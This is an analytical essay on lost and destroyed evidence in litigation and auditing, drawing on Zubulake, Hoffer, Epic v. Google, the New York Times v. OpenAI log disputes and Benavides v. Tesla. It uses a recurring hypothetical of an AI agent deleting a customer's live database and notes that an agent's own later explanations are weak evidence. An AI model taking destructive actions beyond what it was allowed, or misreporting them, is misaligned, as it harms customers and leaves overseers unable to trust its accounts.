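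Suppose the developer in the database case received a letter from the customer's lawyer ten days after the deletion, but nobody changed the 30-day setting and the detailed log expired three weeks later. The developer had a duty to preserve the log and failed to take an easy step to do so. The host can replace part of the log because it recorded the commands it received, but it can't supply the other files the agent had read beforehand, which might have warned the agent that the database was live. That loss probably prejudices the customer, so the judge could let the customer tell the jury about it and forbid the developer to claim that the agent had seen no warning. If an engineer simply forgot the setting, the judge could go no further. If an executive learned of the deadline and told the engineer to let it pass so that the customer would never get the log, the judge could instruct the jury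 to assume that the log was damaging to the developer.

The rule does not apply to the logs of other customers' sessions from four months earlier, because the developer deleted those logs before it had any reason to expect a suit.

### From negligence to intent

Before 2015, the federal appeals courts disagreed about whether losing evidence through negligence could justify an adverse inference. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, said in *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002) that it could. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Clarifies Spoliation Law in Hoffer v. Tellone* quotes the court's reason, that "each party should bear the risk of its own negligence." Several other circuits agreed at least in some circumstances, and most of the rest required bad faith.

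This argument is about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. If one side carelessly loses evidence, it seems unfair to make the other side suffer for it. The argument doesn't assume that the missing document was damaging. The 2015 amendment instead treats an adverse inference as a claim about what the document contained. According to the committee's note, a party that destroys evidence to keep it out of court probably does so because the evidence would hurt its case, but evidence lost by accident could have helped either side.

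Even under *Residential Funding*, a party who relied on negligence also had to show that the lost evidence would probably have helped her. Scheindlin found that UBS had been negligent in losing most of the missing tapes and grossly negligent, if not reckless, in losing those of a human resources employee. She still refused the inference in 2003 because Zubulake had not shown that the lost emails would probably have supported her case. Zubulake had picked the 68 most relevant emails from a restored sample, and none showed that her supervisor's dislike of her was related to her sex. Most of the emails on the most promising missing tape also survived on the next month's tape. Scheindlin did order UBS to pay for new depositions about the loss. She granted the adverse inference in 2004, after more evidence emerged that employees had deleted relevant emails despite the hold.

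After the amendment, courts in the Second Circuit kept citing the older standard until the appeals court settled the matter in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025). Richard Hoffer sued police officers in Yonkers, New York, for using excessive force during his arrest in 2016. An officer testified that he had used his taser on Hoffer twice and that each use generates a video, but that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". The taser's log showed only one use during the arrest. Hoffer's girlfriend testified that at the station she saw another officer with a USB drive and heard that officer say it showed everything the police did and nothing Hoffer did. The trial judge refused to give an adverse inference instruction, and the jury found for the officers.

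The Second Circuit upheld the refusal. It held that the severe sanctions for lost electronic evidence require an intent to deprive the other party of the information, so negligence or even a knowing loss is not enough. The party seeking sanctions must prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not. Some trial courts had required clear and convincing proof, but the Second Circuit thought intent was already hard enough to prove. It also held that the judge may decide whether there was intent without leaving the question to the jury.

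Hoffer lost partly because the records were poor. The trial judge wasn't convinced that a first video had ever existed, since the log showed no sign of it. The judge also reasoned that officers who wanted to hide the first use of the taser were unlikely to have testified to it. Similarly, if an AI agent's scaffolding doesn't log tool calls consistently, a user may be unable to show that a record of the crucial call ever existed.

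*Hoffer* left *Residential Funding* in force for evidence that isn't electronic, which has odd results. In the Second Circuit, a company risks an adverse inference if it carelessly shreds the only printout of a safety report, but not if it carelessly deletes the only file. After an accident with a delivery robot, negligence might be enough for an adverse inference if the company loses the wreck, but not if it loses the robot's log. In *Silvestri v. General Motors* (2001), a court in another circuit approved a harsher sanction for the loss of physical evidence. The plaintiff had failed to keep the car at the center of his claim, perhaps through mere negligence, and the court upheld dismissal because General Motors could no longer examine it.

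### A chat setting as evidence of intent

Courts often have to infer intent from how a company set up its systems, because companies rarely leave behind an order to destroy evidence. The best-documented example is the antitrust suit that Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, brought against Google in August 2020. Google's internal chat program deleted conversations after 24 hours if the "history" setting was off. Google didn't suspend the deletion when Epic sued. It told employees under a litigation hold to preserve relevant chats but let each of them decide which chats were relevant.

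Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in Epic Games v. Google*, which collects extracts from the filings, also gives Google's defense. The company argued that it had taken reasonable steps, that the rule doesn't require perfection, and that Epic hadn't explained why chats would contain anything missing from the vast quantity of emails, contracts and strategy papers it had produced. This is a reasonable argument on prejudice, because the lost chats might have added little if the emails contained the same information.

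But the surviving chats showed employees moving conversations out of the record because they were sensitive. One wrote that "history is a liability". Another said she was on several legal holds, and her colleague offered to take her off the conversation. Judge James Donato found that Google could have turned chat history on for everyone under a hold but chose not to, and that it never checked whether employees followed instructions. He concluded that the company had intended to keep the chats from being used in the case, and ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs for the dispute.

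Donato put off the main sanction until the end of fact discovery, when the plaintiffs would be better able to say what they had lost. According to the Northern District of California's *In re Google Play Store Antitrust Litigation* (2024), a Google employee testified at trial that she had "no idea" which chats were relevant, although the choice had been hers, and Google's chief executive admitted marking emails as privileged when he only wanted them kept confidential. Donato wrote that he could have required the jury to infer that the chats were unfavorable to Google, but he only permitted that inference. He also barred Epic from arguing about Google's conduct before August 2020, when the suit began. The jury found for Epic in December 2023. The Ninth Circuit affirmed in July 2025, in an opinion reprinted in Google's *Stay Appendix* (2025) for the Supreme Court.

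It isn't clear from the verdict whether the jurors used the inference, and the other evidence against Google was extensive. Two more federal judges came across the same chat practices in separate antitrust cases. Ben Edelman's *Google Discovery Violations in In re Google Digital Advertising Antitrust Litigation* quotes them as saying the practices might warrant sanctions or "may well be sanctionable". Both judges found Google liable on the remaining evidence, without needing an adverse inference.

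A 24-hour timer deletes messages about lunch and messages about market power alike, so it doesn't show intent by itself. It became evidence of intent because people could choose which conversations to apply it to. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that let engineers turn off logging for particular agent runs. If the unlogged runs turned out to be mostly the ones that went wrong, a court could infer intent without a written order. Disputes over deleted ChatGPT logs and a Tesla crash recording have since raised similar questions about automatic deletion.

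### England's more flexible approach

English law imposes much the same duty to preserve evidence, but judges follow no fixed sequence of questions and generally need not find intent before drawing an adverse inference. Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) explains that the duty begins once a party contemplates litigation. In the Business and Property Courts, reasonable steps include suspending deletion, writing to current and former employees, and trying to stop outside companies from deleting documents they hold for the party. When a failure to preserve documents has caused prejudice, judges have ordered costs, drawn adverse inferences, required forensic recovery and, in serious cases, struck out a claim or defense. In *Provimi France v Stour Bay* (2022), a party lost documents under an ordinary retention policy because an in-house lawyer, unfamiliar with common-law procedure,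 had not understood the advice about what to keep.

An English judge usually decides a civil case without a jury, so can give missing evidence whatever weight seems right. *From a lawnmower to the North Sea* (Khoury, 2025) describes Rebekah Vardy's libel suit against Coleen Rooney. Vardy said her WhatsApp messages had been lost during transfer to her lawyer, and her agent said her own phone had fallen off a boat. The judge drew adverse inferences. In an Australian case in which Khoury was the forensic expert for the winning side, a former insurance employee reported, five days after a discovery order, that a lawnmower had run over his phone. The court found that he had acted to frustrate his former employer's search for evidence.

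AI prompts, outputs and system logs can all count as "documents" in England, but as of August 2026 the law firm Lewis Silkin knew of no English case about a failure to preserve them.

### Why silence is sometimes proof of the worst

Courts developed the adverse inference through practice, and economists have worked out when it is sound. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that under certain conditions a party gains nothing by withholding information, because everyone will assume the worst. Economists call this the unraveling argument.

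Suppose ten developers run the same safety test and each gets a different whole-number score, from 1 (harmless) to 10 (very dangerous). They can withhold their reports but can't forge them. If all ten stay silent, an auditor can only assume the average score, 5.5, for each. Developers with scores of 1 to 5 will look safer if they publish. Once they do, the auditor knows that the remaining scores average 8, so the developers with 6 and 7 publish too. The remaining average is then 9, which gives the developer with 8 a reason to publish, and then the one with 9. Only the worst developer is still silent, so the auditor knows its score is 10.

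For this to work, the auditor must know that every developer *has* a report, and publishing must cost nothing. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 what happens if some parties may really have nothing to disclose and can't prove it. Add ten developers that have no report, because they never ran the test or no longer have the results, and let their systems be just as dangerous on average as the others. A silent developer may now be hiding something or may have nothing to show. The process stops once the developers with scores of 1 to 6 have published. The silent group consists of the ten without reports, at an average of 5.5, and the four with scores of 7 to 10. Together they average

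(10 × 5.5 + 7 + 8 + 9 + 10) ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4.

The developer with a score of 6 publishes its report because it would look slightly worse if it stayed silent, but the one with a score of 7 looks better silent. The four most dangerous systems therefore look only moderately risky, and the ten developers that had no report to hide look worse than they are. If ninety developers had no report instead of ten, the auditor would estimate the silent group's average score at only 5.6, and the developer with a score of 6 would hide its report too.

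Some discovery rules let the other side learn whether a silent company has no evidence or is withholding it. For example, a company's representative may have to testify about which logs exist and how long the company keeps them. That testimony moves the dispute from Dye's situation toward Grossman and Milgrom's. Outside evaluators can't compel such testimony, so they should be slow to treat a missing test result as the worst possible one.

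### How much a missing record proves

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the strength of the inference. Let D mean that a record is damaging and M that it is missing. Then

P(D | M) = P(M | D)·P(D) ÷ [P(M | D)·P(D) + P(M | not D)·P(not D)].

Suppose 200 of a developer's 1,000 records are damaging. The developer, or someone working there, removes 90% of the damaging records, and 10% of the harmless ones also go missing. The missing records then include 180 damaging ones and 80 harmless ones. When an auditor finds that a record is missing, the chance that it was damaging rises from 20% to 180 ÷ 260, or 69%.

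Now suppose an automatic program deletes half of all records before anyone looks at them, removing 100 damaging and 400 innocent ones. Of the remaining records, 90% of the damaging and 10% of the innocent ones disappear as before, so 190 damaging and 440 innocent records are missing in total. The chance that a missing record was damaging is now only 30%.

| How records disappear | Damaging records missing (of 200) | Innocent records missing (of 800) | Chance that a missing record was damaging |
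|---|---|---|---|
| Selective removal only | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Routine deletion of half, then selective removal | 190 | 440 | 30% |
| Routine deletion of 90%, then selective removal | 198 | 728 | 21% |
| Accidents that affect 10% of both kinds | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Short retention therefore weakens the inference even when the developer is just as dishonest with the records that remain. When 90% of records are routinely deleted, a missing record is hardly evidence of anything. The bottom row illustrates the rule-makers' point about negligence, that a loss unrelated to a record's content can't be evidence about that content.

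These percentages are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. If innocent records went missing 30% of the time in the first case, the 69% would drop to 43%. Courts don't measure such rates, but judges look for facts that bear on them. The 68 harmless emails in *Zubulake* were a reason to set the starting probability low. Some Google employees turned off history when a subject became sensitive, which was evidence that damaging chats disappeared more often than innocent ones, although the timer itself deleted chats regardless of content.

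An auditor can recover much of the lost information by finding out when each record was due for deletion. The 30% figure applies when the auditor can't tell routine losses from others. Of the 630 missing records, the program deleted 500, and those were damaging no more often than the average record. The other 130 went missing although the program hadn't deleted them, and 69% of those were damaging. If a developer deletes logs after 30 days, a log missing after 90 days means little, but one missing after five days is suspicious. An evaluator outside a courtroom isn't bound by Rule 37(e) and can reason this way without proving anyone's intent, but needs the retention schedule and the dates of any changes to it.

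### When destroying a record pays

Sanctions are also supposed to deter. Suppose a developer has a damaging log and would lose an amount *L* by producing it. If it destroys the log and nobody proves intent, it loses a smaller amount, *K*, because the customer has other evidence and the jury may be suspicious anyway. If a court does find intent, which happens with probability *p*, the developer loses *S*, which includes the sanction. Destruction pays if

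(1 − *p*)*K* + *pS* < *L*, which is the same as *p* < (*L* − *K*) ÷ (*S* − *K*).

Let *L* be $10 million, *K* $2 million and *S* $12 million, which is roughly what the developer would pay if it lost the case and had to cover the other side's costs. Destroying the log then lowers the developer's expected loss unless the chance of a finding of intent is at least 80%. That is a lot to expect when, as the Second Circuit observed, proving intent isn't easy and often depends on circumstantial evidence. If the chance were 20%, *S* would have to be $42 million to deter the developer. An adverse inference alone can't deter it, since at worst the developer loses a case it would have lost if it had kept the log.

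The calculation leaves out some strong deterrents. Destroying evidence can be a crime, the lawyers involved can lose their licenses, and the employee who would have to do it gets little of the money saved. Copies and witnesses also make detection more likely. But the calculation does show why the ordinary inference from missing evidence matters as well as the sanction. If jurors became suspicious enough to raise *K* from $2 million to $6 million, the chance of detection needed for deterrence would fall from 80% to 67%. Short retention periods have the opposite effect, because a missing log is less suspicious where most logs are missing.

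Routine deletion before any dispute carries no risk of sanctions, but it also destroys logs that would help the developer find faults and defend itself. The developer must set the policy without knowing which logs will turn out to be damaging. If 20% of them are, and storage is free, deletion benefits the developer only when an innocent log is worth less than a quarter of what a damaging one would cost. In the database case, the developer's best defense was the earlier session in which one of the customer's employees had allowed the agent to remove unused volumes. A very short retention period would have erased that log too.

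### Does the intent test reward carelessness?

One objection to the 2015 amendment is that it gives companies a reason not to examine their own deletion settings. A developer that never checks how long it keeps its agent logs is only negligent when they disappear, and after *Hoffer* a company may know about the loss without facing the severe sanctions. The intent test fits even less well when an AI system deleted the record without any person deciding that it should.

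The rule-makers were worried about excessive preservation. Companies that operated under several courts' differing standards had been spending too much effort and money on it, for fear that a judge would later find a gap and call it negligence. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, another article in *Judicature*, quotes the chair of the drafting subcommittee as saying that the approach would encourage reasonable steps, cure prejudice and deter intentional loss. Excessive preservation of AI records also raises a privacy concern, because a developer that kept every transcript for years to be safe would be storing the private conversations of millions of people who have nothing to do with any lawsuit.

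The rule-makers have the stronger argument about the inference itself, because a developer's carelessness in losing a log is no reason to think the log was damaging. A court that told a jury otherwise would be punishing the developer by saying something that is probably false. Carelessness should still have consequences, and the curative measures can provide them. For example, a judge can forbid the developer to claim that the lost log would have cleared it, which removes the benefit of the loss without assuming anything about what the log contained.

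Whether judges use those measures firmly enough depends largely on how they treat prejudice. If the customer has to show what was in a log that nobody can read, carelessness will often go unpunished, as it mostly did in the *Zubulake* ruling of 2003. The rule allows a judge to put the burden on the developer, which makes more sense where only the developer knew what its logs recorded. Shifting the burden would remove most of the reward for carelessness after a dispute has begun, but it would not protect logs that expired before anyone expected a lawsuit. An auditor looking for rare failures of an AI agent will often need those logs, and only an obligation to keep them for a fixed period, whether or not anyone has complained, can preserve them.

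## Two disputes over AI records: ChatGPT logs and Tesla crash data

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles to train ChatGPT. Other publishers and a group of authors brought similar suits, and a federal court in Manhattan now handles all the suits together. Part of the case concerns ChatGPT's output. A model sometimes reproduces passages of its training text, which the parties call regurgitation. ChatGPT can also fetch a news page and base its answer on it, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. OpenAI's logs of users' conversations are the main evidence of how often either happens.

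Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rules on disputes over evidence, and District Judge Sidney Stein hears objections to her rulings. Neither has decided most of the accusations below. The News Plaintiffs (2026), as the publishers call themselves in court, give the fullest account of these accusations in the motion for sanctions they filed in July. Much of the testimony it relies on is blacked out in the public version.

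### From every chat to 20 million

In January 2025 the publishers asked Wang to make OpenAI keep all its logs. She refused at first, but on 13 May she ordered the company to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, from then on until further notice. According to the Southern District of New York's (2025) summary, the publishers alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its logs since the day the Times sued. The order covered even chats users had deleted. OpenAI objected that keeping those would be an "unprecedented" violation of privacy, according to Law360's *OpenAI: ChatGPT Output Preservation 'Unprecedented' Privacy Violation* (2025). The duty to keep newly deleted chats ended in September 2025.

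Meanwhile the two sides negotiated over a sample. The publishers proposed 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025, asked the court for 120 million in July, and in August accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. They chose the conversations themselves from a list of metadata that OpenAI supplied, covering December 2022 to November 2024.

In October the parties disagreed over the terms of their agreement. The publishers expected the whole sample, but OpenAI (2025) said in a December brief that it had only offered to search the sample for relevant conversations and had never agreed to hand over the rest. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. When she declined to reconsider, she wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind or never intended to produce the logs, and that neither possibility "bode[s] well" for it. Stein upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

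Wang found the whole sample relevant. Conversations that reproduce the publishers' text bear on the publishers' claims, and the others bear on OpenAI's defense because they show what else people use ChatGPT for. Calculating how often ChatGPT reproduces news articles also requires counting the conversations in which it doesn't.

In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce what she called "reservoirs" of 78 million and 10 million more logs, after removing identifying details, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a site that follows AI copyright cases. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI created these logs before it installed a filter to block regurgitation. They should therefore be good evidence of what the model did without the filter, but they are poor evidence of its later behavior. The publishers also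 say the logs contain no RAG conversations. OpenAI had opposed producing them partly because they were unrepresentative.

In their July motion, the publishers ask the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs for any purpose. They also ask it to find that ChatGPT's logs contain, or would have contained, "substantial and systematic" use of their work, and to tell the jury so. OpenAI opposed the motion in August, accusing the publishers of trying to "rewrite history" and of seeking an "end run around proving their case", according to MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026). The company said it had spent millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also described the conduct at issue as routine in a heavily litigated case, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs'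 Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026).

The court appears not to have ruled on the motion yet. OpenAI lists developments in the case on a page titled *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, and a copy from late November 2026 had no entry for a ruling on the motion, though a company might leave out a ruling it had lost. The larger question of whether OpenAI's copying was fair use, and so lawful, was also undecided in early November, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

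### Deletion and compression

The publishers allege that after the Times sued, OpenAI destroyed billions of consumer chats that users had deleted or had held with ChatGPT's history turned off. They say it also destroyed virtually all logs from its API, through which other companies' software uses its models, and kept deleting chats after the May order. Wang has not found a violation. The publishers quote her as describing "how and whether" OpenAI had complied as an ongoing issue at a hearing in February 2026.

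OpenAI (2025) argued in a May brief that its users had chosen to delete these conversations and that it had only carried out their wishes. It added that nobody had shown that the deleted chats differed from the rest. The publishers suspected that they did, since someone who uses ChatGPT to get around a paywall has a reason to erase the evidence.

OpenAI proposed a way to find out. It would draw one random sample from the chats it normally keeps, and another from those chats together with the ones it would normally delete. Suppose the publishers' text turns up in 0.006% of the first sample and 0.008% of the second, and a quarter of the chats in the second group are ones OpenAI would have deleted. The rate among those chats is then

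(0.008% − 0.75 × 0.006%) ÷ 0.25 = 0.014%,

more than twice the rate among the chats OpenAI keeps. The publishers rejected the proposal, which came with a condition that they agree to end the preservation order. Wang later ordered a sampling exercise of her own, using the searchable tables in which OpenAI holds chats for 30 days before it deletes or compresses them. The public version of the motion blacks out the results. In any case, such a comparison can only cover deleted chats that still exist, and those from 2024 were mostly gone.

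Compression causes a different problem because it makes the text of chats unsearchable. OpenAI explained in its December brief that it compresses older chats and moves them to offline storage, leaving only a little metadata, such as the date, searchable. To find every chat that mentions the Times, OpenAI would have to decompress billions of them. The publishers say OpenAI compressed tens of billions of chats on at least 24 occasions during the lawsuit.

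Compression and deletion have different consequences, though the publishers treat them as nearly the same offense. A compressed chat is intact, and OpenAI can recover it at some expense, which is how it assembled the 20 million chats. Rule 37(e) covers only information that a party has lost and can't restore or replace, so it is a poor fit for compressed chats. The publishers have a better argument about timing. They had asked OpenAI to search each month's logs for their articles before compressing or deleting them, and OpenAI answered that it lacked the technology. If that was untrue, OpenAI turned down a search that would have been cheaper than any still possible.

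### What replacement does to an estimate

According to the motion, OpenAI replaced more than a million of the conversations the publishers had chosen because it had deleted them in the meantime, and another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. Together, these replacements make up about 9% of the sample, though the publishers say 10%.

Take 10% for simplicity, and suppose that 1% of the surviving conversations contain the disputed content. That is 180,000 out of 18 million. The 2 million missing conversations might contain none of it, or all of them might. The original sample therefore had between 180,000 and 2,180,000 such conversations, a rate of anywhere from 0.9% to 10.9%. In general, if *s* is the rate among the survivors and *m* is the share that is missing, the original rate lies between

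(1 − *m*)*s* and (1 − *m*)*s* + *m*.

The replacements bring the total back to 20 million, but they don't narrow this range because they are different conversations and contain no information about what was in the missing ones.

The large sample doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the missing tenth either. With 18 million randomly chosen conversations, chance alone would put an estimate of 1% off by only about 0.005 percentage points. The missing tenth creates an uncertainty of 10 percentage points, about 2,000 times as large. A statistician who didn't know about the replacements could report a precise figure that was badly wrong.

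The upper limit is extreme, of course, since nobody thinks every missing conversation reproduced a news article. More moderate assumptions give these results:

| Rate among the missing 10% | Rate in the original sample |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.9% |
| 1%, the same as the survivors | 1.0% |
| 5% | 1.4% |
| 10% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 10.9% |

The missing conversations would have to contain the content 11 times as often as the surviving ones for the true rate to be twice the 1% found in the survivors. Whether that is plausible depends on why they are missing. If they were lost at random, the estimate would still be about right. But the publishers allege that the replacements left too few RAG conversations in the sample. In RAG conversations, ChatGPT had just read a web page, sometimes one of the publishers' own. Their expert's figures are blacked out, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was.

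The metadata list offers a partial check because the publishers drew their sample from it. It should still show when each missing conversation took place, so an analyst could see whether the losses cluster in particular months. But the list was also incomplete. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that the sample excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and the logs of business customers, so even a perfect copy of the 20 million conversations would not cover those.

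A skewed sample can still show that something happened. If it contains a conversation in which ChatGPT recited a Times article, that proves the recitation, whatever happened to the other logs. But nobody can use such a sample to show that recitation was rare. The publishers want to keep using the sample for examples while OpenAI loses the right to rely on it, and this unequal treatment partly follows from that difference. They also want a finding that the copying was "substantial and systematic". Missing logs can't establish that, though they might justify making no finding about how often ChatGPT copied the publishers' work.

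### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI produced the sample on 15 December 2025 after an AI tool made more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. The publishers quote Wang as calling this "mind boggling" at a January hearing and saying that OpenAI had added layers of redaction until the data was "unusable". OpenAI described the redactions as "intentionally robust". It supplied a version with fewer redactions on 22 January.

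Names, addresses and account numbers must be removed from private chats. But a tool that removes names may also remove "The New York Times", and the publishers say that even the second version hid some of their names and web domains. A search for a publisher's domain would then undercount the conversations that had contained it. Unlike a deleted chat, an over-redacted one can be repaired as long as OpenAI keeps the original. The publishers mainly lost time, since they received usable logs only near the end of the period for gathering evidence.

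### What OpenAI said it could not search

The most serious accusation is that OpenAI misled the court about its abilities. In May 2025, OpenAI employee Vinnie Monaco declared under oath that the company had no mechanism to "search a large dataset of output logs" for specific content and would need to build a system to look for matching strings of words. OpenAI had said much the same about its training data in September 2024. The publishers' lawyers and experts then travelled repeatedly to San Francisco to search that data in a locked-down room.

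The publishers now say that OpenAI's staff, under the name Project Giraffe, had already studied regurgitation and built a filter against it. By June 2023, according to the motion, they had collected the 78 million conversations and removed the identifying details, and they had software to test such collections for copied text.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company may be able to search 78 million prepared conversations but not billions of compressed ones. OpenAI made roughly this distinction in early 2026, when it said that it couldn't search *all* its outputs for *any* training data, and that Giraffe had addressed a different question from the publishers'. But Monaco's statement in the declaration wasn't limited to the full archive, and 78 million conversations would ordinarily count as a large dataset. The statement is hard to defend unless the Giraffe tools worked very differently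 from how the publishers describe them. No judge has ruled on whether it was false.

In January 2026, OpenAI sent Monaco to testify for the company on Giraffe and related topics. Wang (2026) found in *Opinion & Order Re: Monaco Deposition* that he was not sufficiently prepared. He had spent between two and five hours preparing and had spoken only to lawyers. He could name only three colleagues on the project, apart from the legal team, and said "don't know" more than 40 times. Wang also found that more than 200 objections by his lawyer had impeded the questioning. She put off any decision on sanctions because OpenAI had agreed to another three and a half hours of testimony.

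That second session, on 8 April, produced most of the testimony behind the July motion. In May, OpenAI told the publishers that the 78 million conversations had been on the inspection computer, among the training data, since April 2025. If so, OpenAI had spent months resisting handing over data that the publishers could already have opened if they had known what it was.

In 2024 the publishers said OpenAI's engineers had erased their search results from an inspection computer. OpenAI replied that the Times had asked for the change that caused the problem, that no data was lost, and that the searches only needed to be run again. It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of the newspaper's use of its models.

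### Whose chats they are

OpenAI's main argument against keeping and producing the logs is that they belong to people outside the case. Users ask ChatGPT about their immigration status, finances and relationships, and have no chance to object when a court orders disclosure. The publishers themselves estimate that at most 0.006% of conversations are relevant, or about 1,200 in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI compared the preservation order to forbidding every Gmail user from deleting email because someone might have sent a copied article.

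OpenAI also pointed out that a chat can still reveal secrets after names are removed, such as an unannounced business plan or details of a journalist's investigation. It therefore offered to search the sample for matching text, hand over the matches, and answer questions about the remaining chats with statistics. It complained that Wang had protected the Times's own chat logs from disclosure while ordering the release of strangers' chats.

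The News Plaintiffs (2025) called all this "simply a pretext" in a November letter. Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but thought the safeguards sufficient: the limit of 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who may see the material. Stein agreed that Wang had "adequately balanced" the interests, as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Stein also reasoned that people have a weaker privacy interest in chats they chose to share with OpenAI than in calls the government wiretapped, and that no case required a court to choose the least burdensome form of discovery.

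The privacy argument is much stronger against the preservation order than against the production order. Preserving everything overrode the decisions of a huge number of users, almost none of whom had anything to do with news articles. Producing a limited sample to a few experts under court restrictions exposes far fewer people. OpenAI's alternative would also have let the company decide which evidence against itself was relevant.

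A small random sample of deleted chats would have eased the first problem. Suppose users delete a billion conversations and OpenAI keeps one in a thousand, chosen at random, and erases the rest as promised. If 0.006% contain the publishers' text, the million saved chats should include about 60 that do, usually between 45 and 75. That is enough to tell whether deleted chats contain the text twice as often as others. Some users would still have a private conversation kept against their wishes, and the sample would be nearly useless for tracing a particular incident. Someone investigating the deletion of a database, for example, needs the log of the session in which it happened, which has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample.

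### A crash file in Florida

The outcome of *Benavides v. Tesla* depended on a single recording of a crash. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged, while the driver reached for a dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Within minutes, it sent Tesla a file with video and other data from the crash.

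Tesla nevertheless maintained for years that it didn't have the data. The plaintiffs' experts eventually examined the car's computer, which had survived. When a computer deletes a file, it usually marks the space as free, and the contents stay until something overwrites them. The experts recovered the crash data and evidence that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, the Associated Press reported.

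In August 2025 a jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyers had told the jurors that Tesla hid or lost key evidence, which may have influenced them. But the jurors were deciding whether Autopilot was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn people about its dangers, so the verdict isn't a finding that Tesla concealed the file. Tesla said it would appeal. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla's next option was the federal appeals court for Florida.

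### How each problem came to light

The publishers found the OpenAI logs by asking questions. They first saw the word "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms that OpenAI's lawyers had attached to an email. They asked about it in letters, requested datasets whose purpose they could only guess, and questioned Monaco twice. Almost two years passed between the email and his second session, and they needed a judge's order to get straight answers. Even then, they learned mainly what OpenAI had and what it could do, and testimony can't recover the chats OpenAI had deleted.

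The plaintiffs in Florida got the data itself because a copy remained on a machine that Tesla no longer controlled. They didn't need a Tesla employee to admit anything, and it made no difference whether Tesla had lied or searched badly. Recovering the data depended on luck, since the computer might have burned in the crash or overwritten the file.

ChatGPT runs on computers that OpenAI controls, so there is no equivalent of a crashed car for an expert to examine. Even if OpenAI destroyed its copies, users may have saved some of their own chats, and companies that use the API may have logs of what they sent and received. But those records are scattered among millions of people, and the publishers would first have to work out whom to ask.

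## How financial auditors treat evidence supplied by the company they audit

Financial auditors routinely work with evidence supplied by the company they audit. The company keeps the ledgers, invoices and bank statements, and an auditor can't ask a judge to make it hand them over. The profession has therefore written detailed rules on how far to trust each kind of evidence and what to do when there isn't enough of it.

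Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a regulator that Congress created in 2002. In 2024 the board amended *AS 1105*, its general standard on audit evidence, to deal with technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to analyze a company's electronic data. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025), so for most companies they first affect the 2026 accounts.

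Many other countries use the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose counterpart to AS 1105 is ISA 500. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the British edition, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). A rewritten ISA 500 is still a proposal. The IAASB's *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework* invites comments on it until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the end of 2027.

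### Sufficient, relevant and reliable

Under AS 1105, an auditor needs evidence that is both sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency refers to quantity. The auditor needs more evidence when the risk of a serious error in the accounts is higher, and less when the evidence is better. But more of the same weak evidence doesn't make up for its weakness. If an agent writes "I checked the permissions first" in a thousand transcripts, the last statement adds almost nothing, because whatever made the first one unreliable probably affects the rest.

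The appropriateness of evidence is its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. Evidence is relevant if it bears on the particular claim being tested. Bicycles in a warehouse are good evidence that the company's stock exists, but not that the company owns it. Similarly, a log of the delete command is relevant to what the agent did to the customer's database, but not to whether the customer had allowed it.

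Reliability depends on the source of the evidence and how the auditor obtained it. The PCAOB gives four general rules:

- Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence from inside the company.
- Information from the company is more reliable when the company has effective controls over it.
- Evidence that the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence that comes indirectly.
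- Original documents are more reliable than copies or scans.

The FRC adds that documents are more reliable than spoken evidence, so notes made during a meeting are more reliable than someone's later spoken account of it.

In the case of the deleted database, the hosting company's list of incoming requests would rank highest, because the host received the commands itself and doesn't work for the developer. The log that the agent's scaffolding automatically produced comes next, provided that neither the agent nor the engineers could edit it. The agent's explanation of its own actions ranks lowest. Although it is written, if the agent composed it afterwards in reply to a question, it is more like an employee's spoken account than the notes of a meeting.

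The ranking has exceptions. An independent source is of little use if it isn't knowledgeable, and a customer may know only what appeared on a screen. An auditor also can't settle every conflict by accepting the higher-ranking source. If the host counted seven requests and the agent's log contains five, the agent's software may have failed to log two of them, or another program may have used the same token. AS 1105 requires the auditor to do the work needed to resolve such inconsistencies.

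### Testing what the company produced

Most of the evidence in an audit comes from the company. Before relying on a report the company produced, the auditor must test either the report's accuracy and completeness or the company's controls over them. The auditor must also decide whether the report is precise enough for the audit.

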